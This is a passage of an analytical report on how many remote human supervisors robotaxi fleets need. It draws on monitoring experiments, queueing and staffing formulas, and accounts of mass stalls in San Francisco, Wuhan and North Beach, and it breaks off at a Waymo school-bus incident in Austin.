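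Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, far more than queues did. When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays, the predicted number of drones per operator in the harder session fell by 36% with the most automated version of the computer support and by up to 67% with the others. One version recommended ways to relieve busy periods in the schedule, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

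The corrected formula wrongly treats a vehicle's waiting time as using up the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell recorded a loss of awareness only when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, so these operators had time to spare. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about missed problems than as a measure of staff time, and it was proposed only as an upper limit. Most of the loss of awareness should disappear if a vehicle calls for help itself, as robotaxis do. It remains if the vehicle fails to recognise that it is in trouble, which Koopman worried could happen with remote assistance.

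### The Coventry experiment

The best-known recent figure is five vehicles per person, from *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University. They wanted to measure monitoring alone, because earlier estimates, which ranged from two to 12 vehicles, had mostly combined watching vehicles with helping them.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 participants each watched three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. A 50-inch screen showed videos of the vehicles on simulated drives around Coventry. A coloured border showed each vehicle's own estimate of its risk, a text message gave its reason for stopping, and a timer showed how long it had stood still. Participants had to spot vehicles that were stuck and assign them to an imaginary remote driver. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a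 stop designed to tempt the participant to act, such as staying put after a light turned green. These stops lasted 51 seconds on average.

Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) concludes that one person can safely monitor up to five vehicles. Participants were most aware with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and call for the remote driver when nothing was wrong.

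Accounts of the result for nine vehicles conflict. According to the paper's abstract, participants could manage temporary surges to nine without significant loss of performance. Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, which covers the university's announcement, reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The abstract is probably more reliable, since it summarises the statistical tests.

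Participants relied heavily on the vehicles' messages, intervening 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and leaving it alone 94% of the time when it did not. They were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, and over half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. When Bogg and Birrell removed the amber border that normally appeared after ten seconds, participants intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers suggest that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle is stationary, and that the border reassured them that the system had registered the stop.

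The experiment tested how well people notice vehicles that have already stopped. Participants did not have to prevent collisions, which might require watching fewer vehicles. They were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring, so professional supervisors might manage more. The number also depends on what the supervisor is watching. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concludes that an experienced operator can supervise the health and status of up to 15 drones, but can control the missions and cameras of no more than three. A status display probably takes less attention than live video of traffic.

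### Watching and answering

Queueing models put the number of vehicles per supervisor in the dozens, and the Coventry experiment puts it at five. The figures are compatible because the models assume that supervisors attend to a vehicle only when it calls for help, while those in the experiment watched vehicles throughout their trips.

If one person can watch five vehicles, each takes up a fifth of that person's time, or 12 minutes an hour. In the running example from the queueing models, each vehicle needs one minute an hour, so the ceiling is 60 vehicles, 12 times as high.

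Figures from the experiment show the same gap. Each vehicle made about six tempting stops an hour, and participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Highways News. If each vehicle had called for help at every one of those stops and a supervisor had spent 13 seconds on each call, each vehicle would have needed 78 seconds of attention an hour, and one supervisor could have served at most 46 vehicles. This leaves out the remote driver, who would still have to move the car.

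Real operations can combine both kinds of work. Shi and colleagues argued that a supervisor who tells a vehicle to ignore an obstacle must watch until the vehicle has passed it. Suppose each vehicle needs one minute of help an hour and five minutes of watching while it passes roadworks. If the supervisor can watch only one vehicle at a time, each takes six minutes an hour and the ceiling falls from 60 vehicles to 10. If the supervisor can watch five at once, each takes two minutes and the ceiling is 30. A company's ratio of vehicles to supervisors may therefore depend more on its rules about watching than on how quickly its supervisors answer.

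Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) review the research in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* and object to business plans in which one person supervises more than 30 vehicles. They argue that fragmented attention and unreliable connections make supervising a vehicle remotely fundamentally different from sitting in it. Their objection is strong if the supervisor is supposed to notice problems, but weaker if the vehicles can recognise problems, stop safely and request help, because the supervisor then doesn't have to keep 30 scenes in mind.

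### Understanding an unfamiliar scene

Measurements of how long people need to understand a new scene vary, partly because they cover different tasks. *FleetScape* allowed five seconds for a drone pilot. The 13 seconds in Coventry include time spent deciding whether a stopped vehicle would move off without help. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report hosted by the British government, gives 3 to 20 seconds for drivers inside an automated car. These drivers can hear the traffic and feel the car move, so remote supervisors may well need longer.

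The time a supervisor takes to grasp the scene has a large effect on staffing. If solving the problem then takes 40 seconds, a supervisor who grasps the scene in five seconds can serve at most 80 vehicles that each call once an hour, while one who needs 20 seconds can serve at most 60.

Remote drivers take longer to understand complex scenes. In *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger (2025) had 47 people take over simulated cars in a city. Some got extra time to see how the situation had developed before taking control, which helped most when the scene was complex. Adding sensor data to the video also improved their performance. The result supports features like Waymo's video rewind for supervisors, but it also means the hardest requests will need the most time before anyone can act.

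More information can also make a scene harder to understand. In experiments for her doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people understood a remote driving scene less well when they also had a rear-view video. In another of her experiments, people decided faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested touch warnings on people monitoring ground and air vehicles. Participants reported better awareness with touch warnings than with visual warnings alone, and no higher workload. These self-ratings may not match what they would notice in an emergency.

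### Several requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided one to four automated cars through simulated motorway roadworks. All requests for help in a trial arrived at the same moment, and participants had two minutes to resolve them. They could keep two requests open but steer only one vehicle at a time.

The next table shows the average workload that participants reported and how far the vehicles strayed from the middle of their lanes, averaged across requests and added up along the route. Lower is better for both.

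| Requests at once | Workload (20-point scale) | Deviation from lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 125 |

Participants also missed more requests and left vehicles unattended for longer as the number of requests grew. This alone doesn't show that divided attention made them worse. Four requests in two minutes leave only 30 seconds for each, so even a supervisor who worked at a constant speed would miss some. The lane deviations are better evidence, because they measure the quality of the guidance each vehicle received.

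How participants gave instructions made a large difference. They drew a path with the mouse, placed points for the vehicle to follow, or chose one of several paths that the vehicle proposed. At the standard zoom level, the route took at least ten drawn paths, seven sets of points or three choices. Average workload was 9.7 with drawing, 8.0 with points and 6.1 with proposed paths, and people missed the fewest requests when they chose a proposed path. Vehicles that propose their own solutions, as Motional's do, should therefore take less of a supervisor's time and attention. Participants had no experience of remote control and the simulation had no network delay, so the absolute numbers don't carry over to a real control centre.

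### Busy supervisors and the queue

In the queueing models, a company can keep its supervisors busier as its fleet grows without making vehicles wait longer. But Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If a 70% limit applies to remote assistance, it removes much of the advantage of a large fleet. The next table adds this limit to the running example, where each vehicle needs one minute of help an hour and at most 1% of requests wait.

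| Vehicles in service | Share of time busy | Vehicles per supervisor | With a 70% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 12 | 12 |
| 600 | 53% | 32 | 32 |
| 6,000 | 80% | 48 | 42 |
| 60,000 | 93% | 56 | 42 |

The limit has no effect until the fleet reaches about 1,800 vehicles. Beyond that size, the company can have at most 42 vehicles per supervisor, which is 70% of the ceiling. The 70% figure may not apply to this work, because it comes from studies of people who operated several systems at once. Agents at the health insurer's call centres were busy 91% of the time, but a supervisor who sends a car through the wrong gap may not be able to correct the mistake, as a tired phone agent can.

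High workload can also slow supervisors down, which lengthens the queue. Suppose 125 people serve 6,000 vehicles and 1% of requests wait. If each request takes 10% longer than planned, 11% wait, and if each takes 20% longer, 55% wait. If each takes 25% longer, all 125 people are busy all the time and the queue grows without limit.

Slower work also makes supervisors busier, which may slow them further. Suppose that each percentage point of busy time above 70% adds half a percent to the handling time. The team then settles at 87% busy instead of 80%, and 8% of requests wait. If each point adds a full percent, the queue keeps growing. These rates are only illustrative, but if supervisors do slow down when busy, a company cannot assume that handling times measured in a quiet month will hold on a busy day.

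Interruptions have a similar effect. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that the rules for assigning new requests to supervisors who are already handling one will affect their workload. A supervisor who leaves a request half-finished has to understand its scene again on returning. If that takes 13 seconds and happens once in every one-minute request, handling time rises by 22%.

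A company could reduce switching by giving each supervisor a fixed group of vehicles, but this would rarely be worth the loss of pooling. Suppose familiarity with the vehicles saves 13 seconds per request. The share of requests that wait for a lone supervisor with 12 vehicles then drops from 20% to 16%. When five supervisors share 60 unfamiliar vehicles, only 0.38% of requests wait.

### Idle and tired supervisors

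Too little work can also cause errors. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, supervisors who get few requests during a shift may become less vigilant. Cummings and Mitchell similarly link too little work to boredom and complacency. The needless interventions with three vehicles in Coventry suggest that people with too little to do may also intervene when they don't need to.

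Idleness is a problem for small fleets and for services that promise immediate help. The team of five with 60 vehicles is idle 80% of the time, and the 45 people who cover merges with a load of 20 erlangs are idle 56% of the time. Idleness probably does less harm to a supervisor who only answers calls than to one who monitors vehicles, because the first doesn't need to spot trouble on a screen. But that supervisor still has to go from doing nothing to making an urgent decision, and in a merge has only seconds to do it.

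Evidence on long shifts is limited. The Coventry trials lasted 15 minutes and the drone sessions lasted 30 minutes, while some supervisors work 12-hour shifts. Powel and Morgansen added a model of human fatigue to their queueing analysis of unmanned aircraft and used it to compare fixed shifts, in which everyone starts together, with staggered ones.

Staggering shifts could reduce the share of requests that wait. Suppose the team of 125 handles a steady load of 100 erlangs, and each person takes 10% longer over requests in the last third of a shift. If everyone starts together, 1% of requests wait during the first two thirds of the shift and 11% during the last, or about 4% overall. If the company staggers the shifts so that a third of the team is always in the last third of a shift, about 2.4% wait throughout the day.

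## What happens when many vehicles need help at the same time?

The staffing formulas assume that vehicles need help independently of one another, but a power cut, network failure, software fault or flood can stop many of them within minutes. Goodall's evacuation scenario did not test this, because each of its million extra cars still called for help only once every 397 hours.

### A tenth of the fleet calls at once

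Under the square-root rule, a large team has a proportionally small reserve. This is enough only because busy moments in one part of the fleet usually coincide with quiet ones elsewhere. Requests with a shared cause do not offset each other. For example, a fault that stops a tenth of the fleet stops 60 vehicles in a fleet of 600 and 6,000 in a fleet of 60,000.

Suppose *s* vehicles call at the same moment, while ordinary requests keep *a* of the *N* supervisors busy. The team then has *a* + *s* requests and can work on *N* of them, so *a* + *s* − *N* must wait. In one handling time, *h*, the supervisors finish *N* requests and *a* new ones arrive. The queue therefore disappears after:

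time to clear = *h* × (*a* + *s* − *N*) / (*N* − *a*)

The last of the *s* vehicles gets an answer sooner than that, because newer requests join the queue behind it:

longest wait = *h* × (*a* + *s* − *N*) / *N*

The next table applies both formulas to the running example. Each vehicle needs one minute of help an hour, and the company has enough supervisors that only 1% of requests wait. Then a tenth of the fleet calls for help at the same time.

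| Vehicles in service | Supervisors | Vehicles that call at once | Time to clear the queue | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 6 | 30 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 600 | 19 | 60 | 6 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 6,000 | 125 | 600 | 23 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 60,000 | 1,077 | 6,000 | 77 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

The largest fleet recovers most slowly because its reserve is the smallest share of its load. Its vehicles still get an answer within six minutes, which would be acceptable on a quiet shoulder. However, if the cause of the surge also makes every request take 20% longer to handle, the team of 125 needs almost two and a half hours to clear its queue instead of 23 minutes.

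Pooling supervisors across cities still helps when the problem is local, but it can slow the response when the problem affects every city. A company with 1,500 vehicles in each of four cities needs 39 supervisors per city, or 125 in one shared centre. If a power cut makes 150 vehicles in one city call at once, a separate city team takes about ten minutes to clear the queue, and the longest wait is 3.5 minutes. The shared centre takes five minutes, and no vehicle waits more than one minute. If a faulty software update makes a tenth of the vehicles in all four cities call together, the separate teams still take about ten minutes, but the shared centre takes 23. The shared centre is slower because pooling allowed the company to cut its reserve from 56 supervisors to 25.

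Bad forecasts have the same effect as a shared cause and, as in the loss model, do more harm to large teams. In *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010) found that the square-root staffing rule works well when the average request rate is only slightly uncertain. When it is very uncertain, planners can do better by weighing the cost of too many staff against the cost of too few, as a newsagent does when ordering papers.

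### Requests that arrive in batches

Daw and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which many tasks arrive at the same moment. In their system, a different person responds to each simulated version of what a vehicle may face. The software may also give the same scene to several people, because a group's answers are more accurate than one person's. Larger batches therefore make the vehicle safer. The researchers considered batches of 100 to 500 tasks.

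Such a system can need a large team even when it has very little work. On the paper's inputs, 1,000 New York taxis would need help about twice an hour in the evening. If each request were a batch of 500 one-minute tasks, the load would be only about 16 erlangs. For every task to start immediately, the company would need at least 500 people, who would be busy about 3% of the time.

A queue works the same way whether one vehicle creates 100 tasks or 100 vehicles create one each, so the result also applies to mass stalls. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, by the same researchers, argues that a burst lasting seconds or minutes is close enough to a batch because staffing decisions last for hours.

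The team of five supervisors with 60 vehicles receives 60 requests an hour and is busy 20% of the time, whether the requests arrive independently or in groups. If they arrive independently, 0.38% of them wait. If they arrive in groups of ten every ten minutes, at least half wait, because each supervisor can start only one request at a time. If they arrive in groups of 20 every 20 minutes, at least three quarters wait. A company would miss this difference if it measured only how busy its supervisors were.

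The number of unfinished tasks can be modeled as a storage process, like the water level in a reservoir that fills in sudden downpours and drains in between. Each batch of tasks raises the number. While there are more tasks than supervisors, every supervisor is working and the number falls at a constant rate. Once there are fewer tasks than supervisors, some supervisors are idle and the number falls more and more slowly. If tasks take one minute on average, it then halves about every 42 seconds.

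In a large batch, the differences between quick and slow tasks average out, so the backlog drains almost predictably. The main uncertainty is when the next batch will arrive. Daw and colleagues proved that the number of tasks, divided by the batch size, approaches this reservoir model as batches and the number of supervisors grow in the same proportion.

Suppose 100 vehicles call at once and 40 free supervisors spend a minute on each. The 60 vehicles left waiting are taken at a rate of 40 a minute, so the queue clears in 1.5 minutes. With 1,000 vehicles and 400 supervisors, it also clears in 1.5 minutes. If the company instead increased the team by a factor of the square root of ten, to 126, the queue would last about seven minutes. To keep waits the same, the team must grow in proportion to the number of vehicles that call at once.

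*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* also tests two shortcuts for setting staff levels. Treating the tasks as if they arrived singly gives too few staff. Working out the staff for one task at a time and multiplying by the batch size gives too many, because it ignores the benefit of letting any supervisor take any task.

Both errors are large in the running example with 6,000 vehicles. Suppose the 100 requests a minute arrive in groups of 100, at random times but averaging one group a minute. Treating the requests as independent gives 125 supervisors, which is too few, because all of them would be busy about 60% of the time. One request a minute needs five supervisors, and multiplying by 100 gives 500, which is more than needed. Solving the researchers' equations gives about 315 if all supervisors may be busy at most 1% of the time. That is 19 vehicles per supervisor, compared with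 48 when requests are treated as independent.

If the groups doubled in size and came just as often, the company would need twice as many supervisors, about 630. If independent requests doubled, it would need about 235 instead of 125, which is less than twice as many. If groups became both larger and more frequent, the number of supervisors needed would also grow by a smaller proportion than the number of requests, but the difference would be smaller than for independent requests.

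### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a supervisor to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for an answer.

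Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that the main outage began at about 1:09 PM. For several hours, Waymo's cars crossed the dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 PM, Waymo began to call some back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, requests for remote help rose far above their usual number and responses slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a response, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

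The fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. According to Waymo's filing, the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them, and some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure evidently counts stops, not cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

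Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and said they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Even if every crossing had taken a minute of a supervisor's time, and all had happened between noon and the suspension, they would have kept only about 20 people busy on average. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, so the average load cannot explain the backlog, but a peak in the early evening could.

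Requests are much more harmful when each car makes them repeatedly than when it makes only one. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout and 40 supervisors are free to help them. Each request takes a minute, so the team can answer at most 40 a minute. If each car needs a confirmation after every 20 minutes of driving, the team just keeps up, and about 45 cars are stopped at any moment, including those that supervisors are helping. If each car needs one after every ten minutes, the team can keep only 400 cars moving. The other 400 are stopped, and each waits about nine minutes for a supervisor. If the request rate doubled in this way, more than 250 cars would be stopped ten minutes later. A similar rise in requests past the team's capacity may be why Waymo's cars managed for hours before they jammed.

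The power cut may also have disconnected cars from their supervisors. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), it knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A car without a connection cannot reach a supervisor, however many are free. Waymo's filing does not list the network outage among the causes.

### The Apollo Go stall in Wuhan

A larger share of a fleet stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that over a hundred cars stopped, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. That was roughly a fifth of the local fleet, since Baidu has more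 than 500 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me*. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes online videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

The cause is less clear than in San Francisco. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, gives the police's explanation but no technical detail. Baidu had issued no official statement when City News Service published *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Unnamed industry insiders cited by EVMagz said a built-in safety response may have stopped the cars. If so, each car behaved as designed, and the danger came from a hundred cars stopping at once on fast roads.

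More remote supervisors might not have helped, because vehicles can be unable to act on advice when their own system has a fault. Somebody then has to go to each car. If 20 field workers took 30 minutes per car, including travel through the jam, they would need two and a half hours to move 100 cars. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles after the outage, which also affected Baidu's competitors.

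### Cruise and the overloaded network

On a Friday night in August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis blocked two narrow streets in North Beach, San Francisco. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise first said a large music festival, held roughly four miles away in Golden Gate Park, had caused "wireless bandwidth constraints" and delayed its connection to the cars. According to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*, a Cruise manager had also told a city supervisor that the festival had affected its remote staff's ability to route cars.

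Cruise changed its account within days. In KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), the company said a pedestrian had deliberately obstructed one car, which stopped and waited for a remote supervisor. More pedestrians got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The cars were driving again after about 15 minutes. Cruise still said limited bandwidth had slowed its supervisors' guidance to several cars. Near the park, the slow connection and the crowds together forced field staff to move some cars.

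The overloaded network therefore seems to have prolonged the North Beach jam but not started it. The jam also shows that one blocked car can lead to several requests for help at once when others queue behind it on a narrow street.

During a network failure, supervisors sit idle while requests build up, and the requests all arrive together when the failure ends. Suppose a company with 900 cars on the road and 26 supervisors loses its connection for ten minutes. At 15 requests a minute, 150 cars are waiting when the connection returns. The team needs another 11 minutes to clear the queue, so the disruption lasts about twice as long as the network failure.

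### Comparing the remedies

A company can add reserve staff, let vehicles make more decisions on their own, take vehicles off the road, or answer the most urgent requests first. The next table applies each remedy to the blackout with 800 cars and 40 supervisors, in which each car requests confirmation after ten minutes of driving.

| Remedy | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Double the supervisors to 80 | about 75 |
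| Halve the requests, to one per 20 minutes of driving | about 45 |
| Withdraw half the cars | about 40 |
| Answer urgent requests first | 400, but urgent cases wait much less |

**Reserve staff** help whenever a person can fix the problem remotely, whatever caused it, but they are expensive. If each request takes one minute to handle, a company needs one supervisor for every 8.6 vehicles to answer a tenth of its fleet at once with no waiting, whatever the fleet's size. If the vehicles can wait up to two minutes, 233 supervisors can serve a fleet of 6,000, or about 26 vehicles each.

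Keeping extra staff on call would cost less than keeping them at their desks. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study with Mitchell, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the US government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At a city hearing in March 2026, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood also asked for a workforce that could grow in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But extra staff must start within minutes. In the blackout example, if they took an hour to log in, about 400 cars would already have stopped.

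**Letting vehicles decide alone** removes work that supervisors would otherwise do. Waymo says it can now mark a region as having lost power, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. This approach is probably the best remedy for problems the company has already encountered, but it does little for new ones and exposes many vehicles to the same mistake. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Stopping to ask for help at a flooded street is a nuisance, but wrongly driving on can endanger passengers.

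**Taking vehicles off the road** works against almost any surge in requests, even one whose cause is not yet understood, because fewer cars send fewer requests. It has to be done quickly, since cars that are already stuck cannot drive home. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge. The company told a city hearing that it had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals.

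Waymo paused its San Francisco service again at about 11 AM on 18 November 2026, after heavy rain flooded streets and several of its cars blocked junctions. A company could limit how many cars it sends into one district, so that a local failure stops fewer of them. The company would lose some rides on ordinary days, and the limit would not help against a software fault shared by the whole fleet.

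**Ranking requests** by urgency shortens the wait for the most urgent vehicles, although the queue stays the same length. Suppose 600 of 6,000 vehicles call at once, and 30 of them are blocking a junction or an ambulance. If the 125 supervisors answer in order of arrival, some of those 30 may wait more than four minutes. If they answer the 30 first, the 25 supervisors who are idle take most of them immediately, and the remaining few wait only seconds. The other 570 vehicles wait barely longer than they would in order of arrival.

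The system has to identify urgent requests, and a stopped car may not detect that it is blocking a fire engine. People at the scene can often see this, but in San Francisco they could not get through to Waymo. During the blackout, the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline dispatchers more training.

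## What reliability can be guaranteed as the fleet grows?

The reliability a company can guarantee depends on which failures it counts. Having enough supervisors can make it very rare that none is free when a vehicle asks for help. But a free supervisor can give a wrong answer, as one did in Austin in January 2026, and a vehicle can make a mistake without asking anyone.

### A share of requests or a number per year

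In the running example, 6,000 vehicles each send one request an hour. If they drive 16 hours a day, they send 35 million requests a year. Coverage of 99.9999%, or six nines, leaves 35 of those requests without a supervisor. If the fleet grows tenfold and coverage stays the same, 350 requests a year go without a supervisor.

A company can promise to answer a fixed share of requests, or to keep failures across the whole fleet below a fixed number per year. Passengers care mostly about the share, because it determines the risk on one trip. A city might care more about the yearly number, because each unanswered request could leave a car blocking an ambulance. Goodall's rule, which compares an unanswered request with a human driver's collapse, limits failures per hour of driving, so like a fixed share, it lets the total rise with the fleet.

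To keep the total at 35 a year, the company has to halve the uncovered share each time the fleet doubles. The next table, calculated with the loss model, shows what each promise requires.

| Vehicles in service | Requests a year | Supervisors for six nines | Uncovered requests a year at six nines | Supervisors for 35 uncovered a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 35 million | 149 | 35 | 149 |
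| 60,000 | 350 million | 1,141 | 350 | 1,157 |
| 600,000 | 3.5 billion | 10,410 | 3,500 | 10,512 |

As the fleet grows, the number of vehicles per supervisor rises from 40 to 53 and then 58 at six nines, and from 40 to 52 and then 57 with a fixed yearly total. The fixed yearly total is the stricter promise, but it takes only 16 more people for 60,000 vehicles and 102 more for 600,000, about 1% of the team in both cases. A large company confident enough to promise six nines could therefore promise a fixed yearly total for almost the same money.

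### Why the reserve grows so slowly

Under the square-root rule, *N* = *a* + β√*a*, the number β sets the size of the reserve. Suppose the company counts every request that waits as a failure, even if the wait lasts only a second. When β is large, Halfin and Whitt's formula for the share of requests that wait simplifies to:

*C* ≈ φ(β)/β = e^(−β²/2) / (β√(2π))

If the fleet sends *R* requests a year and at most *m* of them may wait, *C* must equal *m*/*R*. Taking logarithms gives:

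β²/2 + ln β + ln √(2π) = ln(*R*/*m*)

For six nines, the right side is 13.8 and β is 4.76. The term β²/2 accounts for 11.3 of the 13.8, and its share grows with β, so β is roughly √(2 ln(*R*/*m*)). The number of requests is proportional to the number of vehicles, *n*, so β grows very slowly, like √(2 ln *n*). The next table shows this growth for a company that allows 35 requests a year to wait.

| Vehicles in service | β | Reserve as a share of the load | Vehicles per spare supervisor |
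|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 48% | 126 |
| 60,000 | 5.2 | 16% | 360 |
| 600,000 | 5.6 | 5.6% | 1,070 |
| 6 million | 6.0 | 1.9% | 3,160 |

β rises by only a quarter while the fleet grows a thousandfold. The reserve grows like √(*n* ln *n*), so the number of spare supervisors per vehicle keeps falling.

In the loss model, β grows even more slowly. In the limit that van Leeuwaarden and colleagues derive, the uncovered share is about φ(β)/√*a*, which falls as the fleet grows even if β stays the same. To keep the yearly total fixed, β therefore only has to grow like √(ln *n*), and in the first table it rises from 4.9 to 5.1. For a fixed share of requests, it falls from 4.9 to 4.1.

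The limit formula shows how the reserve grows, but it isn't accurate enough to staff for a strict target. *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula* (2011) proves that the true share of requests that wait is always higher than the limit. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) shows that the gap closes at a uniform rate whatever β is, so the formula remains valid as β grows. But even a tiny gap matters when the target is one in a million. For 6,000 vehicles, the formula gives 148 supervisors and the exact calculation gives 152. With 148, about 157 requests a year would wait instead of 35.

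For a very large fleet, the limits of human attention may matter more than either promise. If supervisors should be busy at most 70% of the time, a load of 1,000 erlangs needs 1,429 people. That is far more than the 1,157 needed to keep uncovered requests to 35 a year, so a request would almost never arrive when everyone is busy.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* is exact for a team of any size. It guarantees only long-run average coverage, and only if requests are independent, arrive at a steady rate and can go to any free supervisor. This coverage, which the paper calls "reliability", does not guarantee that vehicles will avoid crashes.

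Real fleets don't meet the conditions that requests be steady and independent, and a few bad hours can cause more failures than the rest of the year. Suppose the company with 149 supervisors gets 10% more requests than planned for one hour a day. About 157 requests a year would go uncovered in those hours, compared with about 32 in all the others. If a tenth of the fleet also called at once on a single day of the year, the 49 idle supervisors could take 49 of the 600 requests, leaving about 550 uncovered. The total would be far above the promised 35 a year, even though the team is large enough for an ordinary day.

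### The chain of failure

Even perfect coverage would prevent only one of the ways in which remote supervision can fail:

1. The vehicle does not notice that it needs help.
2. It asks for help, but no supervisor is free in time.
3. A supervisor is free, but the connection fails or is too slow.
4. The supervisor misjudges the scene and gives a wrong answer.
5. The vehicle follows the wrong answer.

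A wrong answer does harm only if the vehicle follows it, so the last two chances multiply. The others add up, as long as each is small:

share of difficult situations that go wrong ≈ *u* + *B* + *k* + *e* × *f*

Here *u* is the chance that the vehicle doesn't notice the problem, *B* the chance that no supervisor is free, *k* the chance that the connection fails, *e* the chance that the supervisor errs, and *f* the chance that the vehicle follows the error.

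Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles stop safely if they lose their connection. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, points out that this assumes a vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance. May Mobility reported a worst-case one-way delay of 500 milliseconds and Zoox reported 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. A failed connection, like a busy team of supervisors, is most dangerous when a car is merging.

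No operator has published these five probabilities, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose a vehicle fails to notice one difficult situation in 10,000, the connection fails once in 100,000 requests, a supervisor answers one request in 1,000 wrongly, and the vehicle follows one wrong answer in ten. Together, these failures affect 2.1 difficult situations in 10,000, or about 7,400 a year for the fleet of 6,000 vehicles. The next table adds requests that arrive when no supervisor is free.

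| Supervisors | Requests that find nobody free, per year | Other failures per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 340,000 | 7,400 | 350,000 |
| 128 | 34,000 | 7,400 | 41,000 |
| 137 | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |
| 143 | 340 | 7,400 | 7,700 |
| 149 | 34 | 7,400 | 7,400 |
| 158 | fewer than 1 | 7,400 | 7,400 |

The first 20 extra supervisors prevent about 340,000 failures a year, while the nine who raise the team from 149 to 158 prevent about 34. Halving the supervisors' error rate would prevent about 1,750, or about 50 times as many as those nine.

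Extra staff can do more if they check each other's work. Suppose a second supervisor reviews the answers to the riskiest tenth of requests, and each review takes a minute. The load rises from 100 to 110 erlangs, and six-nines coverage takes 162 people instead of 149. If half of all errors occur in that tenth and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of them, the 13 extra people prevent about 1,600 failures a year. The benefit would be smaller if both supervisors misread the same unclear video. The review would also make the vehicle wait longer for its answer.

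### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 AM, a driverless Waymo car with no passengers came towards a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law then requires drivers in both directions to stop, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

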